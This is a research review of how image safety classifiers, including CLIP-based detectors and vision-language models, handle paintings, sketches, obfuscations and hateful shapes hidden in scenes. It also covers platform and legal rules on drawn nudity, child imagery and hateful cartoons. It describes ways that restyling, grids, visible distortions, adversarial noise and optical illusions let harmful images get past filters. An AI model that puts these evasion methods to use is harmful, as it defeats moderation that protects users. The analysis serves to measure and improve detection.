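Whether CLIP's skill comes from abstraction or exposure may not matter to a platform whose users mostly post ordinary cartoons, paintings and sketches. An encoder trained on millions of such pictures is likely to preserve much of what they show. The experiment is a reason not to treat success on cartoons as proof that a CLIP-based classifier would handle every style, but it is no reason to expect all such classifiers to fail on art.

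A classifier can also lose some of its encoder's ability to recognize paintings and sketches when its final component is trained. CLIP's developers left the encoder unchanged and trained only a small component on ImageNet photographs, as many developers of safety classifiers do with their own images. Accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4% on ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Most of the effective robustness disappeared. The component had apparently learned to use features of the embedding that help with photographs like ImageNet's but not with other pictures.

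CLIP's embeddings carry information about style that such a component could use. As a simple baseline, Mayilvahanan and colleagues computed the average embedding for each of their three groups of images (natural, rendition and ambiguous), then assigned each new image to the group with the nearest average. Without further training of the encoder, this method correctly classified 78% of the natural images and 62% of the renditions in a LAION test sample.

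If all the violent examples in a safety classifier's training set are photographs and many of the harmless ones are cartoons, the classifier could learn to treat a drawn style as a sign of safety. The amount of training also matters. CLIP's developers found that classifiers trained on only a few images per class kept more effective robustness than fully trained ones, though less than zero-shot CLIP. MultiHeaded's 800 training images might therefore have reduced its robustness less than a much larger set of photographs would have, even if they taught it less about harm. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that training the whole encoder on ImageNet also lowers robustness but leaves a significant part of it.

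None of these experiments measured the recognition of harm. A web collection may contain thousands of cartoon dogs for every cartoon of people humiliating a man for his religion, and a model that has learned from the dogs might still miss what the people are doing. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) gives a reason for this concern. The study trained CLIP models on various mixtures of styles and tested them on classes they had not seen in the test style. Models did worse on those classes if their training included other classes in that style than if it included no images in that style at all, possibly because a model learns to associate the style with the classes that appear in it. A safety classifier whose only training drawings were pornographic might then do worse on violent drawings than one trained without drawings, though nobody ran this experiment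 with harmful images.

### Distortions that people can see through

People can also distort a prohibited image to get it past a filter. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) built a test for this at Google, using ImageNet photographs instead of harmful ones. Their 22 transformations resemble those Google had seen in attempts to evade its own image classifiers. They include color changes, geometric distortions, overlaid patterns or text, placement inside another picture, and style transfer.

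The researchers wanted transformations that would confuse networks but not people. For each one, they searched for the settings that most reduced the accuracy of a large network, then looked at 50 examples. If they failed to recognize the object in more than two, they chose weaker settings. They also combined 207 of the ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, because people can't tell similar breeds of terrier apart in a heavily distorted picture.

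Developers could train on 19 of the transformations. Stimberg and colleagues held out the other three for the final test, and a network got credit for an image only if it was right under all three. This worst-case scoring imitates a person who tries several distortions until one gets through. Suppose that a network is right on 80% of the images under each distortion. If it fails on the same images every time, its worst-case score is also 80%. If it fails on different images each time, the score is only

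100% − 20% − 20% − 20% = 40%

The final score is an average over the 16 classes, so each class counts equally. Without this averaging, a network that recognized every dog and nothing else would have scored almost 53%.

Stimberg and colleagues tested more than 30 existing networks that had not been trained on the transformations. The best, a vision transformer, had a worst-case score of about 62%. Larger networks generally did better than smaller ones of the same type, and networks that scored higher on ordinary ImageNet also tended to score higher on the distorted images. MixUp, which blends pairs of images, was the most effective of seven general-purpose ways of altering the training images. Only MixUp and one other method helped with all three held-out distortions.

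Training on the 19 available transformations gave even small networks high accuracy on those 19, but limited improvement on the held-out ones. A 200-layer ResNet trained on all 19 did worse on the held-out distortions than larger networks trained on none of them. The researchers also added the transformations to the training data one at a time. Accuracy on the held-out distortions jumped when a new transformation resembled one of them, then stayed mostly flat. Four training methods designed for distribution shifts gave no significant improvement over ordinary training.

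CLIP's results fit the exposure explanation. Zero-shot CLIP did slightly worse than a comparable trained network on the two held-out distortions that look artificial. It did better on the third, which places the photograph inside an everyday scene, such as on a phone screen. Stimberg and colleagues suggest that similar pictures may have been in CLIP's training data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise reports that CLIP was more robust than standard networks to natural shifts, such as real sketches and paintings, but generally not to the other changes it tested.

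The networks in Google's test are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current encoders would do. But different networks failed on different images. For 87% of the images, scored in the same worst-case way, at least one of five leading networks was right under each distortion. The images therefore still contained the information needed to recognize most of the objects.

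### Familiar styles and new ones

A network can be robust to many styles and still have trouble with the next one. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, CLIP models that had learned from several other styles still varied widely on the one that the researchers left out:

| Style left out of training | Accuracy on that style |
|---|---|
| Paintings | 33.8% |
| Sketches | 30.1% |
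| Clip art | 27.4% |
| Infographics | 13.6% |
| Quick doodles | 4.8% |

Training on a greater variety of styles improved the results, and clip art helped most with sketches. But models trained on pictures similar to the test images still did better. Robustness to new styles thus seems to depend partly on how closely they resemble the styles seen in training. Doodles drawn in a few seconds leave out far more than clip art does, and they may also be harder for any model.

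Even training on one kind of drawing may do little to help a network recognize another. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on the automatic pencil drawings. With one training method, its accuracy on the real sketches of ImageNet-Sketch fell from 20.2% to 15.2%. With another, it rose only to 20.8%. The first method also made the network much worse at recognizing photographs, so some of the loss probably reflects general forgetting. Still, neither result supports the idea that training on pencil-filtered photographs teaches a network to recognize sketches in general.

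*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that CLIP has probably encountered most of the styles in existing test sets, and calls for harder tests with images unlike CLIP's training data. Developers of safety classifiers face the same problem whenever the encoder's training images are secret. They can keep watercolors out of their own training set, but the encoder may already have learned from millions of them. A good score would then show that the classifier handles watercolors, but not how it handles a style that is also new to the encoder.

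Training on ink drawings, which are common on the web, may be enough for a classifier to recognize the ink copy of the pavement scene. But someone trying to get the scene past a classifier can try many unusual styles and needs only one to work.

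## Do safety classifiers still detect harm in stylized or distorted images?

A safety classifier may fail to flag a painting of a stabbing even if its image encoder can recognize ordinary objects in paintings. *UnsafeBench*, the broadest test of complete classifiers, compares eight of them on web and AI-generated images and includes a small matched test with oil paintings.

### Web images and generated images

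Qu and colleagues took their definition of harm from the content policy of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. The policy listed 11 categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. The researchers turned these into 158 phrases and used them to search LAION-5B, which contains billions of images from web pages, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, most of them from Stable Diffusion.

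The searches returned 12,932 images. Two researchers labeled each one independently, and a third decided when they disagreed. The researchers discarded 2,786 images as unusable, for example because of blur or illegible text, and nearly three-quarters of those came from Lexica. Of the remaining 10,146 images, 4,048 were unsafe. The agreement score was 0.47 overall, 0.49 for web images and 0.46 for generated ones, so people found both kinds about equally hard to judge.

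"Unsafe" is a broad term here. OpenAI's policy covered politicians, ballot boxes and the treatment of disease, so a picture of a vaccination can count as unsafe. Its sexual category covered nudity in general. The researchers judged every image by its content and intention, whatever its style, so a painted nude should get the same label as a photographed one.

They tested the five conventional classifiers described earlier (NudeNet, LAION's detector, Stable Diffusion's checker, MultiHeaded and Q16) and three VLMs (LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V). Each VLM judged every image three times, with differently worded instructions, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They counted a refusal to answer as a verdict of unsafe.

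GPT-4V did best overall, with an F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for InstructBLIP and 0.55 for LLaVA. The average F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Q16 and GPT-4V failed to flag the same 58 hateful images, some of which showed tattoos of neo-Nazi symbols.

Seven of the eight classifiers cover sexual content, so it is the best category for comparing the two sources. The table gives their F1 scores.

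| Classifier | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |

Training data can't fully explain these results. NudeNet and MultiHeaded each did better on the kind of image they had learned from, and LAION's detector fits the same pattern. But LLaVA improved even more than MultiHeaded, although its developers trained it mainly on web images.

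Part of the difference arises because F1 depends on the share of test images that are unsafe. In the sexual category, 352 of the 510 web images were unsafe (69%), compared with 331 of the 544 generated ones (61%). A classifier that flagged everything would score 0.82 on the web images and 0.76 on the generated ones, a drop of 0.06 with no change in its behavior. On the web images, it would beat five of the seven classifiers in the table. The scores of Stable Diffusion's checker and LAION's detector fell by more than 0.10, too much for this effect to explain. Much of NudeNet's smaller drop might come from it.

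The effect is much larger for hate, because only 10% of the generated images in that category were hateful, compared with 22% of the web images. GPT-4V's F1 for hate fell from 0.556 on web images to 0.254 on generated ones. If the overall error rates given earlier had applied to both sources, its F1 would still have fallen from about 0.50 to 0.30, so roughly two-thirds of the apparent decline may reflect the lower share of hateful images among the generated ones.

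The violence category gives clearer evidence that some generated images were harder to classify. Unsafe images were slightly more common among the generated images (45%) than the web images (39%), which should have raised F1. Yet Q16's F1 fell from 0.693 on web images to 0.612 on generated ones, and GPT-4V's fell from 0.774 to 0.712. This doesn't show that style was responsible, because the subjects may also differ. A search for violence may return news photographs on the web but fantasy battles on Lexica.

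### The same photographs as oil paintings

Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by similarity and examined the most typical image in each group. Among the generated images that classifiers passed, two of the four groups of sexual images showed nudity in an artistic style, and three of the four groups of violent images were artistic depictions, such as scenes of fighting. Other missed images were grids of four or nine smaller pictures. These examples suggest that style matters, but if most pictures on Lexica look like art, most of the errors there would too, even if style had no effect.

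The researchers therefore ran an invariance test. They chose 20 sexual and 20 violent photographs from LAION-5B that the relevant classifiers had flagged correctly. They used NudeNet and LAION's detector for the sexual images and Q16 for the violent ones. An image generator gave each photograph an oil-painting style at six strengths, from slight to heavy. The researchers also made grids of four, nine and sixteen images from each photograph.

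Detection generally fell as the painting effect got stronger and as the grids grew. Each painting had a matching photograph, so differences in subject matter between web and generated images can't explain the result. This is the study's most direct evidence that changing the look of a harmful picture can change how a classifier labels it.

The sample can support the general direction of the result, but it is too small to estimate precisely how much detection fell at each strength. After checking the variations by hand, the researchers kept only 17 of the 40 originals, which left 102 paintings and 51 grids. Each strength had at most 17 paintings, so one changed verdict moved a detection rate by at least about six percentage points. If a classifier flagged 13 of 17 paintings, for example, its detection rate would be 76%, but the true rate for similar images could plausibly be anywhere from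 50% to 93%.

The design also makes some decline likely. Every photograph began with a correct verdict, so the detection rate started at 100% and could only fall. A photograph that a classifier had barely flagged might no longer be flagged after almost any edit. The researchers could have checked for this by having the generator redraw the photographs as photographs at the same six strengths. If detection had fallen just as much, the oil-paint style would not have been the cause.

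The test also included no harmless photographs turned into paintings, so it can't show whether the classifiers became worse at telling harmful images from harmless ones or just flagged fewer images overall. Lowering the cut-off might fix the second problem but not the first. The selection also left out hate, so the test doesn't directly measure how Q16 would classify an oil painting of the pavement scene.

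### Newer models on the same benchmark

The three VLMs in the study are now old, and one might expect their successors to do much better. *SingGuard* (2026) gives F1 scores for newer models on the benchmark's test portion, where GPT-4V had scored 0.72:

| Model | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | General-purpose VLM | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.1 | General-purpose VLM | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General-purpose VLM | 0.72 |
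| SingGuard-4B | Guard model | 0.80 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Guard model | 0.84 |

GPT-5.1 probably recognizes the content of pictures at least as well as GPT-4V did, since it scored 0.86 on a test of pornography and 0.88 on hateful memes in the same study. Its lower score on this benchmark more likely arises because its definition of harm, or the policy in its instructions, differs from the DALL·E policy behind the labels. A model that doesn't classify a ballot box as harmful loses points here however well it recognizes ballot boxes. Qu and colleagues' own detector, PerspectiveVision, was trained on part of the benchmark and also scored 0.84, so learning the benchmark's definitions clearly helps.

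Google's test of its own guard model shows how much the labels matter. For *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google relabeled 603 of the benchmark's test images under narrower policies, which prohibit things like explicit sexual acts and gratuitous gore. So few images in the violence and dangerous content categories still counted as harmful that Google reported false alarms for them instead of F1. Under the new violence labels, the guard model LlavaGuard wrongly flagged 87% of the harmless images when it used its own policy and 60% when it used Google's. Some of those false alarms would have been correct detections under the original labels.

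Current classifiers also give different results on generated images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on almost eight million AI-generated pictures. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of the pictures, while 14.7% were flagged by at least one of the four. The classifiers follow different policies, which must explain some of the gap, and the comparison can't show how much of it is due to the look of the images.

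None of these newer results separates paintings from photographs, so they can't show whether the drop in the oil-painting test has disappeared. A high overall score could hide a large drop. Suppose 90% of the harmful images in a test are photographs and 10% are paintings. A classifier that catches 90% of the photographs and 40% of the paintings still has an overall recall of 85%.

### Faint noise and visible changes

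Developers sometimes report that a classifier is robust because its verdicts survive random noise. Qu and colleagues tested this on images that each classifier had judged correctly. The noise changed no pixel value by more than 1% of its range. On web images, six of the seven classifiers they tested kept at least 99.5% of their verdicts, and LLaVA kept 94.5%. (They left GPT-4V out of these tests.)

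These figures provide little evidence about whether a classifier recognizes harm. Noise this faint is hard to see and hides nothing in the picture, but it also barely affects most of the surface statistics that a classifier might use as shortcuts. A program that flagged images for being dim or reddish would also reach the same verdict on nearly every image with or without the noise.

Random changes also tend to cancel out. Imagine a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, where every weight has the same size a. If each pixel value goes up or down by ε at random, the score typically changes by about

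a × ε × √d

If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the total is

a × ε × d

The second change is √d times as large as the first. A 224 by 224 color image has d = 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388. Real classifiers are more complicated, but most behave roughly like weighted sums when the changes are tiny.

In other tests, Qu and colleagues used algorithms to find image changes of the same maximum size that would alter a classifier's verdict. Under the most effective algorithm, no more than 0.3% of verdicts stayed the same for any of the five conventional classifiers, compared with 71% for LLaVA on web images and 59% on generated ones. A person would see almost no difference between the original and altered images, so the conventional classifiers' verdicts evidently depend on patterns that people don't notice. But the algorithms used the models' internal calculations,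 which outsiders usually can't access in a commercial service.

Most of the classifiers were less stable on generated images than on web images, even though the test included only images they had classified correctly. Qu and colleagues attribute this partly to lower confidence, because the conventional classifiers tended to score generated images closer to the cut-off, where a smaller change was enough to reverse the classification. Accuracy alone can therefore miss a classifier's weakness on an unfamiliar kind of image.

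Visible changes are a more demanding test than invisible noise, as Google's obfuscation benchmark showed for everyday objects. In *Old Tricks, New Models* (July 2026), Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues reported that three commercial moderation services reversed some of their verdicts after simple, visible changes that left the images recognizable to people. A classifier that withstands invisible noise may therefore still fail on changes like these.

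### Hateful shapes in an image's layout

Some images show an ordinary scene up close, such as a forest or a damaged building, but from further away the scene's light and dark areas form a word or symbol. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on 1,571 such images in which the hidden word or symbol was hateful. Four of the six researchers had also worked on *UnsafeBench*.

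Three annotators checked that people could see the shapes. They recognized the shape immediately in 1,031 images, and in the other 540 only under easier conditions, such as in a blurred or shrunken copy. The annotators had an advantage over an ordinary user scrolling past because they knew which words and symbols might appear, but they still missed 59% of the hidden words at first.

The researchers also tested the classifiers on 62 plain images of the same words and symbols. The table shows the percentage that each detector flagged and includes two of the study's nine VLMs.

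| Detector | Plain words | Hidden words | Plain symbols | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 65.2% | 3.3% | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| Microsoft, multimodal service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| Microsoft, image service | 0% | 0% | 12.8% | 0.9% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
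| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |

The plain images are needed to interpret the rest. OpenAI's service flagged only one of the 39 plain symbols, so its failure on the hidden ones is not evidence of how it handles layout. The service has a coverage gap, and Alecci and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation limits its hate category to text. Google's service and Microsoft's image service also missed most of the plain symbols and all the plain words.

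Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 15 of the 23 plain words, even though its 17 concepts all concern sex or nudity. CLIP can read text in images to some extent, and its embeddings of certain slurs may lie close to the checker's sexual concepts. If so, the checker correctly flagged those slurs, but for their similarity to sexual concepts rather than for their actual harm.

Q16 and the two VLMs recognize most of the symbols when they are plain, so their results on the hidden versions are more informative. Q16 flagged 33 of the 39 plain symbols (84.6%) but only about 237 of the 967 images with hidden ones (24.5%). If each symbol appeared in roughly the same number of images, Q16 flagged at most about 29% (24.5 ÷ 84.6) of the images hiding a symbol it had recognized when plain.

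Even that figure may overstate how well Q16 recognizes the hidden symbols. Q16 flagged 25.8% of the images whose symbol people saw at once and 19.0% of those whose symbol was hard to see. The difference would probably be larger if it were responding to the symbols. Some flags may have been responses to the scene, since a picture of a damaged building can look "morally negative" with nothing hidden in it. The comparison in the table doesn't include similar scenes without hateful shapes, which would have shown how often Q16 flags the scene alone.

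GPT-4o scored perfectly on the plain images, but a high score was almost certain because the researchers had removed every candidate that it did not consider hateful or sensitive. Its collapse on the hidden versions is still striking. The percentages for the VLMs are averages over three sets of instructions, one of which told the model that the image was an optical illusion and asked it to look for disguised letters or symbols. Even when the models were told to reason step by step, the best result, from LLaVA-Next (a newer version of LLaVA), was only 10.2% of the hidden words and 9.0% of the hidden symbols flagged.

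A model might fail to flag these images because it doesn't detect the hidden shape, or because it detects the shape but doesn't classify it as hateful. To distinguish the two, the researchers had the VLMs identify what was hidden, and added 260 images that concealed only a digit. GPT-4o correctly identified 7.4% of the digits, and Gemini 2, the best of the nine models, identified 9.5%. Digits aren't hateful and break no policy, so the main problem was detecting the shape. The results don't show whether current models, which are several generations newer, would do better.

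### Why the encoder misses the shape, and how blurring helps

Qu and colleagues place the blame on the encoder. All the open models in their study use vision transformers, and most use CLIP's. The researchers offer three pieces of evidence about CLIP:

- Images of the same scene had similar embeddings, whichever hateful word they contained.
- The embeddings were closer to a description of the scene than to the hidden message.
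- A map of the encoder's attention highlighted the right areas for words such as "truck" and "red bricks", but not for the name of the hidden symbol.

The evidence shows that the scene dominates CLIP's embedding, and the researchers suggest several causes. CLIP learned from few images of this kind, and captions usually describe the most obvious content of a picture. CLIP also produces one fixed embedding for each image, whereas a person can look again and ignore the details. The researchers did not train encoders that differed in only one of these factors, so the evidence can't show which is responsible.

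In the oil-painting test, changing the surface of a picture appeared to weaken a classifier's response to its content. Here, the encoder recognizes the content of the scene quite well, but that content keeps it from recognizing a second, larger shape. A classifier that no longer relied on texture could therefore still miss the symbol, because it could respond to the trucks and bricks instead.

People can often see such a shape more easily by squinting or stepping back, and an operator can do something similar for a classifier. A common method, called Gaussian blur, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. If a pattern of light and dark repeats every λ pixels and σ is the width of the blur, the fraction of the pattern's contrast that remains is

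e^(−2π²σ²/λ²)

A blur with σ = 8 removes most of the scene's detail and leaves the large shape. Brickwork that repeats every 16 pixels keeps less than 1% of its contrast, while a shape with a wavelength of 256 pixels keeps about 98%. A second step spreads out the brightness levels, which makes the shape stand out more.

This combination helped more than any other image adjustment that Qu and colleagues tried. It raised the share of images that Q16 flagged from 21% to 82%, and the share that GPT-4o flagged from 3% to 70%. The models had not changed, so the improvement supports the idea that fine detail had kept them from recognizing the shape. It also means that they were capable of recognizing the symbols.

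But these are detection rates for hateful images. They don't show how many harmless pictures the models would flag after the same treatment, and Q16 in particular might react to a dark, blurry image whatever it contained. Blurring also destroys details that matter in other pictures, such as small print or a tattoo. A platform would probably have to check both the original and the blurred copy and flag an image if either one failed. If each check wrongly flagged 5% of harmless images and their errors were independent, the combined false positive rate would be

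1 − 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 9.8%

which is nearly double the rate for one check.

The researchers also trained and tested classifiers on about 3,000 illusions, half hateful and half containing harmless shapes such as digits, apples and chairs. When they left CLIP unchanged and trained only a small component on its embeddings, the classifier was right on 62% of test images, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When they retrained CLIP's encoder as well, the best version was right on 94%. Unlike the blurring results, these figures include harmless images, so a classifier could not have reached 94% by flagging everything. However, the training and test images came from the same collection, with the same limited set of hateful words and symbols. The retrained classifier may have learned those particular shapes, so its score doesn't show that it would detect new ones.

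## Is a drawing of something harmful itself harmful?

An invariance test assumes that a harmful photograph and its painted copy should get the same label, but some policies treat them differently. If a platform prohibits nude photographs but permits nude paintings, a classifier that flags only the photograph is correct on both images, yet the test would count the unflagged painting as an error.

Suppose an artist paints copies of 100 nude photographs. A classifier flags 90 of the photographs and 10 of the paintings, all copies of flagged photographs, so its retention is 10 ÷ 90, or about 11%. If the policy bans nudity in any form, the classifier has missed 90 of the 100 paintings, but if the policy permits painted nudity, it has wrongly flagged 10 and the ideal retention would be zero. A retention figure therefore means little until the tester states which policy the labels follow.

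### Reasons to ignore the medium, and reasons not to

Qu and colleagues ignored the medium when they labeled *UnsafeBench*, but in a footnote they call it an open question whether unsafe content stays unsafe in art. Ignoring the medium is practical because annotators never have to decide whether a picture is art. It also makes sense for harms that consist mainly of a message, since a cartoon that mocks a religious group can insult its members as much as a photograph can.

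Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view on nudity in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*. They assume that platforms should not censor artistic nudes, because nudity has long been a subject of art, and removing these works restricts artists' freedom of expression and can damage their careers. To separate art from pornography, they use contrasts from art scholarship, such as contemplation versus arousal and originality versus formula. These contrasts concern purpose and quality, not medium, so a nude photograph can be art and a drawing can be pornography. Riccio and colleagues accept that the contrasts oversimplify, since some artists blur the line on purpose and scholars disagree about whether pornographic art can exist.

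Another reason for leniency is that a drawing may have no real victim. Taking a photograph of abuse requires abuse, and every new copy can harm the person in it again, whereas an artist can draw the same scene from imagination. But artists can draw real people without their consent. And a hateful cartoon can harm real people even if every figure in it is imaginary, because its target is the group the figures represent.

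Drawings might also upset viewers less than photographs do. That would be a good reason to treat drawn gore more leniently, since much of the harm in gore is the shock of seeing it. It would be a weaker reason to treat hateful drawings leniently, because a cartoon can spread contempt for a group without shocking anyone. The pattern-swapping experiment that Redies and colleagues describe can't show whether drawings are less upsetting, because copying a picture in ink changes much more than its coarse and fine patterns.

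### Nudity on platforms

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, treats nudity in physical art differently from nudity in photographs and digital images. Under its *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy, it removes nude photographs, AI-generated nudes and other digital nudes, whether or not they look realistic. It permits "real world art", such as photographs of paintings and sculptures. If nudity is the focus of the artwork, Meta shows it only to adults, after a warning label.

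Meta's rule therefore allows a photograph of a nude oil painting on Facebook but prohibits a digital nude in the same style. An image generator made all the paintings in the *UnsafeBench* oil-painting test, so the rule would prohibit the explicit ones, although they might look much like paintings that Meta permits. A classifier that receives only the image may be unable to apply this rule, because the verdict depends on how the picture was made.

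Meta says it restricts nudity because some users are sensitive to it and because removing sexual imagery by default helps keep out non-consensual and underage material. The second reason fits the exception for statues and paintings, but it less clearly supports a ban on digital drawings that nobody could mistake for a real person.

The exceptions also depend on context. Meta permits some nude photographs that show protests, breastfeeding or victims of famine or genocide, and it may let adults see otherwise prohibited content if the post is satire. It applies a stricter version of *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* to advertisements, with some exceptions for art and health. A museum could be allowed to post a painting on its page but not to use it in an ad, so the same image can have two correct labels under Meta's rules.

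Meta's rules differ for other harms. *Child Sexual Exploitation, Abuse and Nudity* prohibits pictures of non-sexual child abuse unless they come from real-world art, cartoons, films or video games. Its ban on child nudity also covers children who are not real. *Adult Sexual Exploitation* bans images of non-consensual sexual touching, except in real-world art where the people are not real.

A company that sells a classifier to many platforms can't build all these rules into one verdict. Hive leaves the choice to its customers by offering components that treat art differently:

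| Hive component | How it treats artwork |
|---|---|
| Main sexual content, sexual activity, nudity | Like photographs |
| Underwear, swimwear, sex toys | Like photographs |
| Realistic sexual content | Passes classical art and textbook diagrams, flags animated pornography |
| Bras, panties, cleavage, negligees, bodysuits | Flags photographs only |
| Presence of a baby or toddler | Always counts a drawn child as absent |

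A drawing of a woman in a bra should thus trigger the underwear component but not the bra component. In an invariance test, a verdict that changes with the medium is a fault in the underwear component, while the bra component is at fault if its verdict stays the same.

Hive also has components that identify an image's medium, which customers can use to exempt art from their other rules. This separates what a picture shows from whether the platform allows it. But some of the definitions are odd. The component for drawings does not count sculptures. Another component sorts images into photographs, illustrations and mixtures. It treats a photograph of a painting as an illustration if only the painting is visible, but as a photograph if the frame is visible too. A platform that exempted nude illustrations might therefore block a photograph of a framed nude painting, then allow it once a user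 cropped out the frame.

A service that turns photographs into drawings can check the photographs instead of the drawings. *A Framework for Portrait Stylization with Skin-Tone Awareness and Nudity Identification* (Kim, Kim and Nam, 2024) describes a service from the comics company Naver Webtoon that checks users' photographs for nudity before turning them into comic-style portraits. Part of the check searches an automatically generated caption for sexual words, and the operator can change the word list to suit regional norms, since some cultures consider bikini pictures explicit. A platform that receives finished drawings can't use this approach because it has no original photograph to check.

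### Drawn sexual images of children

The law is stricter about drawings that sexualize children. Under a 2003 U.S. law, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, a drawing, cartoon, sculpture or painting can be criminal even if the child never existed. The work must be obscene, or it must depict certain graphic acts and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

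Sexual photographs of real children can be illegal even if they are not obscene. The appeals court opinion in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), on Law.co, cites two Supreme Court decisions to explain why the law treats these photographs differently from computer-generated images. In 1982, the Court allowed states to ban sexual images of real children because making them involves abuse and circulating them adds to the harm. In 2002, it struck down a broader ban that included computer-generated images, because nobody had abused a child to make them. The government had argued that offenders could use such images to seduce children and that the images encourage abuse, but the Court found neither argument sufficient.

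Anderegg allegedly used Stable Diffusion to make realistic images of children who did not exist. In August 2026, the appeals court held that he had a constitutional right to possess obscene images of this kind in his own home, but he still faced charges of producing and distributing them. The judges were uneasy because AI-generated images can now be almost indistinguishable from photographs of real abuse, but they considered themselves bound by the Supreme Court's decisions.

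Crude cartoons can also lead to a conviction. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit heard the appeal of a man whom a jury had convicted of receiving obscene material after officers found three anime images on his computer. His lawyers argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) that the government may not punish someone for an obvious cartoon that involved no real child. The appeals court had already rejected the claim that the child must exist, because the statute explicitly excludes that requirement. The two sides disagree about whether the absence of a victim should matter when the content is obscene.

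In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* also bans private possession of a pornographic image of a child if the image has certain sexual content and is "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". According to the Act's official notes, the offense covers images of imaginary children and carries a maximum sentence of three years. A law-journal article, *Possession of prohibited images of children* (2013), argued that the offense was already too broad and that Parliament should limit it.

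This offense excludes photographs and realistic imitations of them, because other laws cover those. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children* tells prosecutors to consider whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. The answer determines which law applies, so a drawn style does not make an image legal. The law on photographs also covers tracings, so two similar drawings could fall under different laws if one artist traced a photograph and the other worked from imagination.

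A classifier that looks for illegal material of this kind therefore has to cover drawings, but it can't determine from the pixels alone whether a drawing is illegal. American courts assess obscenity partly by community standards and consider the work as a whole. In Britain, a picture that would count as pornographic by itself may not if it is part of a longer story. A moderation system can flag the image for review, but the reviewer may need to see the rest of the comic it came from.

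### Hateful cartoons and a wrongly removed one

The absence of a real victim is a much weaker defense of hateful cartoons. OpenAI's definition of hate, which Qu and colleagues used for *UnsafeBench*, includes negative stereotypes and comparisons of groups to animals or objects. It does not distinguish between photographs and drawings, so a classifier that follows it should flag both the photograph of the pavement scene and the ink copy.

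In 2022, Meta's policy on violent and graphic content covered posts that celebrate the suffering or humiliation of others, but the company told the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, that the policy did not apply to cartoons. On a platform that combined this rule with OpenAI's definition of hate, the photograph of the pavement scene could break two rules and the ink copy only one. Testers would then need to check both whether a classifier had flagged the image and which rule it had applied.

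Meta gave that explanation in a case about a cartoon it should not have removed. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes the drawing, which a Facebook user in Colombia posted in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. It imitated the national police crest but showed three officers with raised batons kicking and beating a person on the ground, with blood under the person's head. The words on the crest translate as "Baton and Kick."

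A human reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of prohibited material from criminal organizations. Meta's system converts each image in such a bank into a short code, called a hash, and looks for matching images on the platform. In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the cartoon, the system matched it to the bank and removed it. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different policy, on violence and incitement. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

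The system had removed other copies of the cartoon too. Users appealed 215 of those removals and won 210 of the appeals. The high number of successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank, and it stayed there until the Oversight Board took up the case.

The error came from a person who mislabeled the image, not from a classifier misreading its style. The matching system was right that the images it found were copies. The case also shows why recognizing violence in a drawing is not enough to justify removing it. A good detector would correctly report that the cartoon shows a beating, but the artist drew the beating to condemn it. Meta's procedure requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters that bank, and the cartoon was still mislabeled, so human review doesn't guarantee correct labels either.

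### Nude art that classifiers flag

Riccio and colleagues measured how often nudity classifiers flag art. They tested three: NudeNet, a version of Yahoo's OpenNSFW2, and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble. They used three sets of images:

- 143 contemporary works by almost 80 artists, all of which social media companies had removed between 2016 and 2023. The artists had given them to Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against such removals.
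- 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection.
- 3,043 recent pornographic images from Reddit.

The researchers labeled all the art safe and all the pornography unsafe. The table shows the percentage of each set that the classifiers flagged.

| Classifier | Removed art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
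| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

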